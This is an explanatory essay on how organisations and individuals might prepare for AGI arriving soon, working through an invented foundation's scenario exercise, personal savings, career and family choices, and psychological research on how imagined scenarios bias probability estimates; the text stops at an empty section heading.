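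Several readers noticed that Hobbhahn had assumed governments wouldn't react in time. One argued that a plan built around government action would involve very different work. Hobbhahn encouraged the reader to write that plan, saying that writing his own had helped him set priorities. By October 2026, AI companies were privately rehearsing for public anger, but these rehearsals don't meet his request because outsiders can't improve a plan they haven't seen.

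Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, gave similar advice to ordinary organisations in 2024. He had noticed that very few were planning for AI to keep improving, even in their ten-year plans. He suspected this was partly because both believers and skeptics took talk of superintelligence as a reason not to plan. He described four futures (a plateau, steady growth, exponential growth and AGI) and told organisations to consider all of them instead of choosing an official one. A plateau at the level of 2024's models is no longer possible, but the rest of his advice still applies.

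BCG, a consultancy, tells chief executives that they "cannot really prepare for true AGI". It defines AGI as AI that matches the best people at every mental skill and quickly learns what a company's staff know. Such AI would leave people no mental work to do, and even companies that sell physical goods would suffer when their customers lost their wages. BCG argues that because no preparation would help in that world, leaders should prepare for AI that remains excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

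BCG's conclusion follows only if nothing a company does today would be useful after AGI arrives, and BCG doesn't go through a company's contracts and decisions to check. BCG also accepts that governments might keep AGI from most buyers, and companies could prepare for a world where AGI exists but they can't use it.

### How many organisations have a plan

There is no good count of organisations that plan for AGI, but there are related measures. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings by American public companies. The share that named AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. Most of these companies probably weren't thinking about AGI, since they mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. Many gave no detail about what they would do about the risks. Cautious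 lawyers may also have caused some of the rise, because the regulator had repeatedly warned companies to describe AI accurately.

Larger companies show a similar pattern. Fortune (2025) reports that one in five S&P 500 companies named AI-related cybersecurity threats, and 41 named changing or uncertain regulation.

Diligent's *Boards Double Down on Scenario Planning, but 90% Lack AI Tools* reports on an autumn 2025 survey of 200 American company directors. It found that 84 per cent had significantly changed their approach to rising risks, and nearly half had broadened the scenarios they considered. Their crisis exercises focused on cyberattacks (63 per cent), economic shocks (58 per cent) and changes in regulation (56 per cent). AGI could cause all three, so some boards may be preparing for some of its effects without calling it AGI. Diligent sells software to boards, so its warning that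 they lack AI tools calls for caution.

The consultancy KPMG comes closest to claiming that organisations are ready. KPMG (2026) wrote, when announcing a survey of 2,500 technology executives, that leaders were already preparing for quantum computing and artificial superintelligence. Its evidence was that 78 per cent of organisations agreed they must take more risks on emerging technologies, but an organisation can agree with that and have no plan. The full results, in KPMG's *Global tech report 2026* (2026), show that 56 per cent said their technology plans quickly became outdated and 78 per cent still used their established processes to evaluate new technology.

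### An invented foundation

Suppose a foundation helps people who can't easily leave home, such as carers and disabled people, find office jobs they can do remotely. The foundation and its figures are invented. It has 12 staff and gives away £6 million a year, half of it in three-year grants to colleges that teach bookkeeping, customer service and similar skills. Each January it signs a new £3 million round of these grants, which it pays in three yearly instalments of £1 million.

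In December 2026 the staff agree on a condition set 18 months ahead:

> By Monday 5 June 2028, several companies sell AI that can do any job a person can do from home at a computer. It works as well as a competent employee and costs a tenth as much. Anyone in Britain can buy it. Employers have stopped advertising most remote jobs but haven't yet dismissed many people. The foundation still has its present plans, rules and forms of agreement, and the government hasn't responded.

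This AI is less capable than BCG's version of AGI, and roofers and nurses still have work. The date falls in the middle of the foundation's grants, so on 5 June 2028 the foundation would still owe colleges £3 million, most of it for training people to do jobs that hardly any employers are offering.

The staff write down their first actions alone and then compare lists. The grants manager wants to ask the colleges to teach something else, but the agreements fix the course and the number of places. The director wants to spend £500,000 on emergency help, which only the board can approve, and the board next meets in September. When the facilitator asks who would tell the board that the news was real, everyone looks at the same programme officer. By the end of the session they have six gaps:

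| Gap | Action it blocks | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Grants can't be reopened | Moving money out of courses for vanished jobs | Agreements that fix the course for three years |
| The board meets quarterly | Approving any new grant above £50,000 before September | No rule for urgent decisions |
| One person follows AI | Telling the board what the AI can do | A programme officer who reads about it in her spare time |
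| Nobody tracks graduates' jobs | Choosing which grants to reopen | Figures on how many people finish each course |
| No contacts in care work or the trades | Finding better uses for the money | A list of 30 colleges that all teach office skills |
| Staff judge applications largely by the writing | Choosing fairly among thousands of polished applications | Two people who read 400 applications a year |

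The staff took longest to notice the last gap. If AI can do any remote job, it can write grant applications, and a charity could spend just a few pounds to apply to every foundation in the country.

### Pricing three repairs

Four of the gaps are cheap to close or at least to narrow. For the other two, the staff consider three more expensive repairs. One is a clause that lets the foundation and a college reopen a grant. Another is to replace three-year grants with one-year grants. The third is a full change of programme, in which the foundation stops paying for office courses and pays for training in care work and the trades. They estimate each repair's cost and benefits in thousands of pounds, then work out its break-even probability:

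| Repair | Cost (*C*) | Benefit in the scenario (*B₁*) | Benefit otherwise (*B₀*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopening clause | 15 | 400 | 10 | about 1% |
| One-year grants | 120 | 300 | 0 | 40% |
| Full change of programme | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0 | 75% |

The clause costs £15,000 in legal fees and staff time. The staff think that in the scenario it would let them move £400,000 that would otherwise buy almost nothing. Even without AGI, it would be worth about £10,000, because colleges sometimes lose a tutor or close a course. The clause therefore breaks even if the probability of the scenario is (15 − 10) / (400 − 10), or 1.3 per cent.

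One-year grants would free another £300,000, from colleges that refused to reopen their agreements. The order of the repairs matters because, without the clause, one-year grants would free the whole £700,000 and their break-even probability would be only 17 per cent. A foundation that priced each repair separately could easily pay for the same benefit twice.

The board now needs a rough idea of how likely the scenario is. If Conrad's 50 per cent over six years were spread evenly, it would give about 12 per cent for the next 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would probably put it much lower, and the AI Futures Project much higher. The clause is worth including on almost any of these views, while changing the programme isn't worthwhile even at 65 per cent, the top of the AI Futures Project's range for the end of 2027. Only the decision on one-year grants depends on which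 forecasters the board believes.

The staff should still check whether the clause is that cheap. A college that might lose its grant halfway through may hire tutors on worse contracts or keep more money in reserve. If this costs the colleges £20,000 in total, the break-even probability rises to about 6 per cent. The clause therefore shouldn't let the foundation cancel grants at will. A fairer version would guarantee the college six months' notice and let either side propose a new use for the remaining instalments.

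The clause will cover all £3 million that the foundation would owe in June 2028 only if the foundation adds it this month. That sum consists of one instalment from the January 2027 round and two from the January 2028 round, and the foundation hasn't signed either round yet. If it waits until February, the clause won't cover the £1 million instalment from the 2027 round.

The same dates help the board decide on one-year grants. Shortening each round costs £60,000. In the scenario, shortening the 2027 round frees £100,000 and shortening the 2028 round frees £200,000, because the later round has twice as many instalments left. The break-even probabilities are therefore 60 per cent for January 2027 and 30 per cent for January 2028, a difference that the single figure of 40 per cent did not show. The board can sign three-year grants next month and decide about the following round when it knows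 more.

### What the board decides

The board approves this list:

| Repair | Decision | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening clause | Add it before the January 2027 round | Grants manager |
| Rule for urgent decisions | Let the chair and director approve up to £500,000 together | Chair |
| Second person to follow AI | Give two people half a day a month each | Director |
| Record of graduates' jobs | Ask every college from spring 2027 | Grants manager |
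| Contacts in care and the trades | Pay £40,000 for two trial courses | Programme officer |
| One-year grants | Keep three-year grants in January 2027; set a trigger for January 2028 | Director |
| New way to judge applications | Start if applications double within three months | Grants manager |
| Full change of programme | Drop it | Nobody |

The trigger for one-year grants is a test in November 2027. The programme officer will collect ten tasks from jobs that graduates do, such as a month's accounts for a café or a day of customer emails, and give them to the best AI on sale. Three employers will mark the results. The January 2028 grants will run for one year if at least eight results pass, at no more than a quarter of what an employee would cost, or if nobody has finished the test by 1 December. The test is useful only if the result would change the board's mind, so the members agree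 in advance that a pass would put their estimate above 30 per cent and a fail would leave it below.

Conrad's reader might say that the board has avoided the most important question by dropping the change of programme. The board has at least worked out the cost of moving to care work and the trades. A member who believes that £1.5 million would do £15 million worth of good in AI safety would get a break-even probability of 10 per cent, or less if the work would also help in other scenarios. That disagreement is about the value of AI safety work, so better forecasts of AGI won't settle it. The foundation would also have to check whether its legal purpose, helping people into work, allows it to fund AI safety work. Meanwhile, the two trial courses give it somewhere to start if it has to leave office training quickly.

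### Changing one assumption

The staff have assumed that anyone in Britain can buy the AI, but this may be wrong. According to BCG, the American government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of the risk of cyberattacks, though it later reversed the order. Suppose that in June 2028 only American companies can use the AI, but they can still sell the finished work abroad.

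Remote jobs would still disappear, because a British shop could pay an American company to answer its customers' emails, but they would probably disappear more slowly. If this halved every benefit in the scenario, the clause would still be worth having, though its break-even probability would rise to about 3 per cent. One-year grants in January 2028 would break even only if the scenario were 60 per cent likely, instead of 30. The full change of programme would cost more than it brought in even if the scenario were certain.

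Five of the six gaps remain. The flood of applications doesn't happen, because British charities can't buy the AI either, so the foundation is right to wait before redesigning its application process.

The trigger fails badly, though, because the programme officer would test the best AI on sale in Britain, find it mediocre and report no problem while American companies took the jobs. The foundation can catch this by tracking how many of its graduates find remote work. If 60 per cent usually do so within six months, a fall below 45 per cent could require the board to meet within a fortnight. The staff can't measure this until they have a record of graduates' jobs, so that record is more valuable than it seemed on the first list.

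### A hospital, a small firm and a ministry

If a hospital's managers imagined the same AI, they would expect little change on the wards, because nurses and surgeons can't do their work remotely. But the AI would read every scan within minutes, which would send more patients to operating theatres that were already full. The managers might also find that nobody had decided who is responsible when a doctor overrules the AI and is wrong. If the hospital stopped training radiologists, it would need years to replace them, so it should decide how many it wants to keep before it is tempted to save money by cutting training.

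The owner of a six-person translation firm can change the budget the same day, so she doesn't need a rule for urgent decisions. She might instead find that two clients provide half the firm's income and can leave with a month's notice, while the office lease runs until 2031 and her house secures the bank loan. Her cheapest preparation might be to negotiate a right to end the lease early.

A ministry has more money than either, but much of what it would want to do in the scenario would need a new law or the agreement of other departments. One real example is the US Department of Defense, which has orders to prepare for AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, required the department to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must write a policy for AI systems that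 "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", estimate the money and people the department will need, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

The committee has named leaders and a deadline, but the law gives it no staff or budget. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act, warn that its busy members may hand the work to less powerful subordinates, who could write an acceptable report and leave the hard disagreements for later. The committee only has to meet every three months, so it might hold three or four meetings before the report is due. As of 30 June 2026, no public information showed whether it had met or existed, though the law doesn't require the department to announce this.

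Some members of Congress wanted to go further, and in June the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the department's AI work. The initiative could provide the staff that the department's committee lacks, but only if it came with funding. The department's committee will continue until the end of 2027, but the law sets it no further deadlines for most of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to use those months for hearings and requests for briefings, like the one Senator Jim Banks sent to the department in March 2026.

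## Asking the question about your own life

One person can change their plans in an evening, without waiting for a board or Congress. But they have no staff. The charity gave each gap to one person and had a trustee ask about it, whereas someone who decides to build up savings has to do both the saving and the checking. Individuals also have less to fall back on. If one of the foundation's 30 colleges closes its bookkeeping course, the other 29 carry on, but most people have one job and one home.

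Some personal choices are also very hard to undo. The foundation can be free of a bad grant within three years, but someone who puts off having a child for five years may not be able to have one later. A degree takes years as well as money, and owning a house can make it hard to leave a town with no work.

In the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI* (2025), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that people should plan for the scenarios in which their actions matter, unless they are almost certain that AGI will bring either death or abundance. He is responding to people who think personal preparation is pointless because one of those two outcomes will happen.

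A person can use the foundation's scenario, in which AI can do any remote job at a tenth of the cost by June 2028, and ask what they would wish they had done about each part of their life.

### Levin's eleven suggestions

The longest published list of advice is *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) by John-Clark Levin, who studies the path to superhuman AI and thinks AGI will probably arrive within a decade. It is for people who accept this and want to know what to do differently. The right-hand column below adds what someone would lose by following each suggestion if AGI didn't come.

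| Levin's suggestion | Cost if AGI doesn't come |
|---|---|
| Take the family trip to Italy now instead of saving the money for decades | Less money in old age |
| Avoid motorcycles, binge drinking and other large risks | Some lost fun |
| Don't rush into having children | It may be too late |
| Copy irreplaceable files to drives kept off the internet | The price of a drive |
| Don't assume that a medical condition is permanent | Perhaps a missed treatment |
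| Don't agonise over small sacrifices for the environment | Slightly more pollution |
| Learn to enjoy slow activities such as gardening | None |
| Spend more time with elderly relatives | None |
| Assume that AI will one day identify you in any public recording | Some needless caution |
| Build friendships and people skills | None |
| Become kinder, wiser and more trustworthy | None |

Most of this is good advice with or without AGI. But the suggestions about savings, children and medical treatment depend on AGI arriving roughly when Levin expects and on what it then does. These are also the ones other writers dispute.

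### Work

Someone who lost office work to AI in June 2028 would probably wish they had found out earlier which parts of their job AI could do. In *The skills AI will make more valuable* (2025), Todd argues that AI lowers the value of skills it has and raises the value of skills it lacks, so average wages should rise before they fall. His favourite example is radiologists. AI has been good at reading images for years, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time doing so, and their employment in the United States has grown.

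Cash machines halved the number of staff each bank branch needed. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for 20 years. Teller employment fell only once people could bank on their phones. Even while total employment was growing, a teller whose branch closed still had to find another job.

Economists' models differ on how long wages would stay high. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, wages rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash some years later. In Korinek and Suh's model, they collapse as the economy nears AGI. It would be unwise to choose a career that works under only one of these models.

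The anonymous guide *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) says most career advice is shallow, soon out of date or meant for a tiny elite. The last objection applies to Todd's suggestion of working on AI itself, but he also has advice for everyone else. He told Qureshi (2026) that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because office jobs still pay much more and plumbers' wages may take a long time to overtake them. The student should look for the parts of office work that AI finds hard, such as managing people or making messy judgements. Someone already torn between college and a trade now has a stronger reason to choose the trade.

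Todd also encourages people to move into work that makes AI safer. He thinks many can do so within months, because organisations in the field need managers and writers as well as engineers. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up making it more powerful, which is a reason to ask what a particular job would involve before taking it.

### Saving more or saving less

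People with opposite expectations argue for saving less. Levin thinks that if AGI goes well, money will add much less to a person's life in 2040 than it does today, and if AGI goes badly, that person may be dead. He concludes that people in their thirties or younger should usually prefer spending a dollar now to spending it after 2050.

Elon Musk expects a good outcome, in which AI and robots make retirement savings unnecessary within 10 to 20 years, according to Terzo (2026) in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion, Says Saving for Retirement Is Pointless*. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had backed him in July, according to Raw Story's *Treasury Secretary claims Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026). Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, puts the chance that AI ends humanity above 50 per cent and no longer pays into his 401(k), an American workplace pension,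 according to Esposito (2026) in *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*.

Todd thinks people should save as much as they can. Spending 20 per cent more for five years might buy an extra holiday each year, but someone who spends everything and then finds that AGI hasn't arrived has no pension. He cites Merton's portfolio problem, a standard economic model used to calculate how much of their wealth a person should spend each year. In the model, the chance that money becomes worthless is a reason to spend sooner. Todd says that even when this chance is large, a person following the model would spend only 1 or 2 per cent more than usual.

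He also thinks money could become more useful. Companies would need enormous sums to build data centres and robots, so investors might earn far more. They could also buy things nobody sells today, such as treatments that slow ageing. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers what happens when human labour has almost no market value. People who can't earn anything would depend on what they own or what others give them. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely, in favour of the descendants of today's most patient AI investors.

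Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argues that this doesn't make every pound saved before AGI precious. In *Open Thread 415* (2026), he calculates that if the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million, but someone with no savings could live as well as before if governments and donors shared out 1 per cent of the new wealth. He thinks the main danger is a long gap between people losing their wages and the growth that would make up for it, so they need enough savings to get through that gap. The $25,000 would reach $2.5 million only if shares grew as fast as the economy and the owner didn't have to sell them to pay the rent.

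Alexander's argument leaves less to dispute. Levin told a reader who challenged him that he was talking about young people saving for retirement in a world like that of 2026, and that savings can also give someone flexibility in the near term. So both camps can support a cash reserve, and they disagree mainly about saving for the 2050s. On that, Todd has the better argument for most people, because unlike Musk, they could have to live on a state pension if they didn't save and turned out to be wrong.

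*AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion, partly because Americans can empty a retirement account early by paying income tax and a 10 per cent penalty. This reason doesn't apply in Britain, for example, where most people can't withdraw from a private pension until they are 55, or 57 from April 2028.

The same writers disagree about debt. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, thought that long-term debt at a fixed rate might pay off in an AI boom. Mowshowitz advises against large debts other than a mortgage, because a loan due in 2033 may have to be repaid in a fairly normal world. Even a mortgage ties up money and makes it harder to move. Todd thinks living outside a city would have advantages in a pandemic or a war, but somebody who moves far from their friends and employers to get them would face the drawbacks every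 week.

### Health and family

Levin thinks medical advances could let people now in their thirties live far longer than they expect, so they might lose several times as many years in a fatal motorcycle accident as they would without those advances. Accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58 per cent of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44. He therefore recommends driving carefully and looking after one's mental health, which people can do whether or not they believe the forecast.

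Levin's advice to patients needs more care. When a doctor says someone will "never" walk again, Levin takes this to mean not for 5 to 20 years, and suggests that patients should often put staying alive ahead of risky treatments that might cure them now. That could be right for someone whose condition is stable, but someone in severe pain would suffer every day while waiting for a cure that might not come.

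Levin expects fertility medicine to improve so much in the 2030s that having a child in your forties will be about as routine as having one in your thirties is now. Todd suggests only that people who don't mind whether they start a family now or in five years might wait, since they will know more by then and may have urgent things to do first, though he adds that many people do have a preference.

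Mowshowitz tells people to have children, because he thinks a child's life is worth living even if the world then ends. In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, Norman (2026) agrees with six of Levin's suggestions and disagrees most with the one about children, though he wants to think more before having any himself.

The advice to delay having children is weakest for older women, whom it affects most. A woman of 25 can wait five years at little risk, but a woman of 38 would be relying on fertility treatments that don't exist yet. If they don't arrive in time, she may never have the child she wanted. But if she has a child now and AGI arrives in 18 months, she will face a frightening time with a baby and perhaps no job.

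### Data, security and supplies

Norman doesn't try to prepare for human extinction, which no bunker would prevent, or for a world that carries on as normal. He prepares for a "messy middle" of pandemics, cyberattacks and unrest. His shopping list is short:

- a reusable respirator with suitable filters, for about £20 to £40, and practice in checking that it fits
- a password manager, two-factor authentication, and a backup of important documents and photographs kept offline
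- food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks

He also wants families to agree that nobody will send money in response to an urgent message until they have confirmed it another way. This is free, but it only works if the family agrees before someone calls with a faked voice asking for help.

Norman would spend perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on all this, then go back to helping prevent disasters. This limit is as useful as the list, because people can always find more to buy. He thinks people with plenty of space and money might reasonably keep supplies for a month or two, but the benefit is less clear.

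### A paralegal and a degree

Suppose a 38-year-old paralegal in Leeds earns £30,000 a year, spends £2,000 a month and has £25,000 saved. She is considering a two-year law degree that she could take in the evenings from January 2027. It costs £18,000, with £9,000 due each January, and she thinks it would lead to a job that pays £6,000 a year more after tax.

She also wonders whether to stop paying into her pension. Her contributions reduce her take-home pay by £100 a month, but tax relief and her employer's money turn that into £200. Finally, she wants to know whether to keep £6,000, three months' spending, in cash. She tests each choice against AGI in 18 months, in ten years and not in her working life:

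| Choice | In 18 months | In ten years | Not before she retires at 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the degree | Loses £18,000 | Gains £30,000 | Gains £150,000 |
| Keep paying into the pension | Gives up £1,800 for £3,600 that she can't touch for 17 years | Has about £29,000 that she can't touch for nine years | Has about £135,000 |
| Keep £6,000 in cash | Pays three months' bills | Pays three months' bills | Covers an illness or a lost job |

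The pension figures for the two later dates assume that her investments grow by 4 per cent a year above inflation. The figures for the degree assume that she gets the better job as soon as she graduates and keeps it until AGI arrives or she retires.

The cash reserve is the only choice that clearly helps in all three scenarios. She already has the money, so to close this gap she only has to decide never to let her savings fall below £6,000. Continuing to pay into her pension comes close. Stopping now would give her less than one extra month's spending if AGI arrives in 18 months, and would lose her much of her retirement income if it never arrives.

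The degree is a harder decision. If she takes it and loses her job in June 2028, she will be six months from graduating, with £7,000 left, enough for three and a half months. Without the degree, her savings would last a year. Even if the ten-year scenario is the only alternative, the degree still makes money on average unless she thinks the 18-month scenario is more than about 60 per cent likely (the break-even probability). But that average treats a pound as equally valuable whether or not she has a job, and she would be without the £18,000 when she needed it most.

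She can make progress on this without knowing when AGI will arrive. The degree pays for itself if she keeps the higher salary for three years after graduating, so she needs to estimate whether firms will still pay more for that job at the end of 2031. She can ask the partners at her firm whether they plan to keep hiring junior lawyers, and test the best AI on a few invented cases like those juniors handle.

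She can also ask whether the university would let her pay by module and take a break. If it offers twelve modules at £1,500 each, she can start with one and stop if the partners stop recruiting. Meanwhile, following Todd's advice, she can volunteer for client interviews and court visits, which are harder for AI to do than drafting.

The exercise also turns up gaps unrelated to the degree. Hardly anyone outside her firm knows her work. She also doesn't know her notice period or how much redundancy pay she would get, but she can look up both in ten minutes.

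### A three-year plan, two years later

At the end of 2024, the organiser of several small workshops on short timelines used ideas from about 50 participants to write advice for people who expected AGI by the end of 2027. The organiser advised them to plan year by year and do everything faster, for example by applying for the job they wanted instead of first spending a year collecting credentials. The organiser also advised them to stay healthy and avoid debt, since a government that took control of AI companies might require security clearances.

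The forecast behind the advice has a mixed record so far. It predicted that AI agents would competently do several-day coding tasks by the end of 2026, and METR's measurements are close to that if a 50% success rate counts as competent. It also predicted that the American government would impose control bordering on nationalisation in late 2026, which hasn't happened. In February 2026 the organiser moved the median date for AGI to the end of 2029, saying that the predictions for 2025 had been slightly too high and that AI had affected the world less than expected. The new date was almost four years away for someone already more than a year into a three-year plan.

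The workshops' advice has held up better than the AGI date. Someone who applied early for a good job or stayed out of debt has no reason to regret it. But anyone who had gone further than the workshops advised and spent their pension would now need to replace that money.

### What the exercise can cost

A machine-learning engineer described how coming to expect radical change within about 15 years had affected their life. They had left a comfortable job to work alone on AI safety for much less money, stopped paying into a pension and agonised over whether to have a child. They slept worse and developed nervous tics and bad habits from anxiety. Exercise, time outdoors and treatment for a sleep problem helped. One person's account can't show how common this is, but others said they were also sleeping less or had stopped saving.

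Mowshowitz saw friends make dramatic choices of this kind and argues that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for those who think disaster is likely. Living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month, but he thinks it soon feels empty. It can also make people dread an ordinary future they haven't prepared for, and make it painful to admit a mistake. He recalls that RAND's nuclear strategists, who understood the danger as well as anyone, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough, but the war they feared never came.

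A person can write a plan without carrying it out. *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* says that "Preparation isn't execution" and warns against, for example, cashing out all one's savings. The paralegal might write down what she would do if her firm closed, including whom she would ring and what she would stop buying, then carry on with her life.

News can take up as much time as planning. Todd suggests choosing about five good sources and reading them at a set time, then doing something else. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he followed forecasts of the probability that a nuclear weapon would hit London, because a sharp rise would have been a reason to leave. He could then ignore most other news about the war.

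### One afternoon a year

Norman's week of preparation only needs to happen once. After that, an afternoon a year is probably enough:

1. Spend half an hour giving the best available AI three tasks from your own work, leaving out anything confidential.
2. Spend an hour on work, savings, health, family, data and supplies. For each, write down one thing you would wish you had done if AI could do your job by the summer after next.
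3. Cross out anything that you would regret if AGI never came.
4. Choose at most two of the remaining items and put a date beside each, as an if-then plan.
5. Put next year's afternoon in the calendar and stop.

Couples should write their lists separately before comparing them, since one may be counting on savings that the other plans to spend. Nobody should make an irreversible choice on the same afternoon they do the exercise. They can wait a month and talk to someone who disagrees with them about whether AGI is close.

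A real change, such as an employer announcing that it will stop hiring for the person's role, is a good reason to repeat the exercise early, but a worrying headline usually isn't. Anyone kept awake by the question can skip it, because a cash reserve, an offline backup and two weeks' food are worth having regardless of AGI.

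## How the exercise can mislead

The paralegal in Leeds may finish the exercise more convinced that AI will take her job by June 2028, though she has learned nothing new about AI. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. This does little harm to someone who only wants a list of gaps. But someone who then compares their estimate with a break-even probability could spend a lot of money because imagining the scenario raised that estimate.

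### Imagined events seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the other students did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ.

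Some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference. Carroll suggests that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Reynolds and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested then believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Repetition can strengthen the effect, which is a drawback of doing the exercise every year.

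A facilitator who tells a group that AGI "arrived on Friday" may get more ideas from them, but may also leave them overestimating the chance that AGI will arrive.

### Why detail is persuasive

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

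An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both includes a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. Adding the invasion made the story less probable but more convincing, because it gave the suspension a believable cause. Each forecaster saw only one version, but seeing both doesn't always help. When practising doctors compared a rare symptom with the same symptom plus a common one, they ranked the combination as more probable 91 per cent of the time.

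The charity's scenario about first-time claimants has the same structure:

1. AI that can do most office work goes on sale by the end of 2028.
2. The town's large employers buy it within a year.
3. They dismiss staff instead of finding them other work.
4. Many of those people need benefits they have never claimed.
5. They come to the charity for help.

If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). Someone who accepts each step as likely could easily conclude that the whole story is likely too. For the whole story to have an 80 per cent chance, each step would need a chance of about 96 per cent.

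Tversky and Kahneman also warned of the opposite mistake, that people tend to underestimate the chance of an outcome that can happen in many different ways, each of them unlikely. The charity might need a second person to check appeals because the senior caseworker falls ill, resigns, has a baby or goes on jury service. If there were ten such reasons, each with an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 40 per cent. A single story about AI makes the need for a second checker look more dependent on AI than it is.

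Small changes to a question can reduce the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. This fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25 per cent when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 per cent with both changes. A facilitator could similarly ask about each step of a scenario, "In how many of 100 possible futures does this happen?", before asking about the whole scenario. Nobody has shown that this works as well for questions about AGI as it did for the health survey.

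Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that relying on them to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading.

### Too many possibilities

Philip Tetlock tested how splitting a question into scenarios affects experts' probability estimates, as Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, experts estimated the chance that Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100 per cent, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into many smaller scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony, and the probabilities added up to 158 per cent on average.

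Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds "foxes", and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 209 per cent. Even when adjusted to add up to 100, the foxes' forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Mind Wide Open*, adds that the exercise raised people's probabilities for events that didn't happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. He concludes that it isn't hard to make people too open-minded. But Canada stayed together, so anyone who took a break-up more seriously was bound to look worse on that question. If it had broken up, the scenarios might have looked like excellent preparation.

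The simplest protection is to write probabilities down before the session. Suppose the trustees' average estimate for the surge of first-time claimants is 8 per cent before the session and 16 per cent after two hours of imagining hungry families. The £20,000 standby service is worth its price only if the probability is above about 12 per cent, so only the later estimate justifies paying for it.

The trustees should use the morning's estimate unless somebody can name a new fact. If the finance manager mentioned during the session that the town's largest insurer was already testing AI on its claims desk, that is a good reason to raise the estimate, but being able to picture the queue is not. The notetaker can help people avoid mistaking the scenario for a prediction by writing "in the scenario, employers dismiss their office staff" and never "employers will dismiss their office staff".

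### Experiments that found benefits

Other experiments suggest that scenarios can improve people's judgement. In 1993 Schoemaker asked business students for ranges around their forecasts of figures such as market share and profit margin, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. This was probably an improvement, since people are often too sure of their forecasts. Schoemaker suggested that a detailed story makes an unusual future seem more plausible than it is, which offsets people's excessive confidence in the future they expect.

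But the study of students had no control group, and a later experiment with one suggested the opposite. In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 people read one scenario, two or none before making forecasts for the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

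Researchers still disagree about Schoemaker's explanation. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report that they failed to extend his findings in a similar experiment. Schoemaker objected to how they compared his study with later ones that used different procedures. In their reply, Derbyshire and colleagues agreed that he had proposed the conjunction fallacy as an explanation without testing it directly, and said that no single experiment could settle the question. There are at least 23 methods of building scenarios, and researchers have tested few of them.

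Scenarios may also reduce *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. Trustees show this bias if they would buy an agent described as getting nine appeals in ten right but reject it when it is described as getting one in ten wrong. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reported an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so they may only have felt that they decided better.

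### What one scenario does to experts

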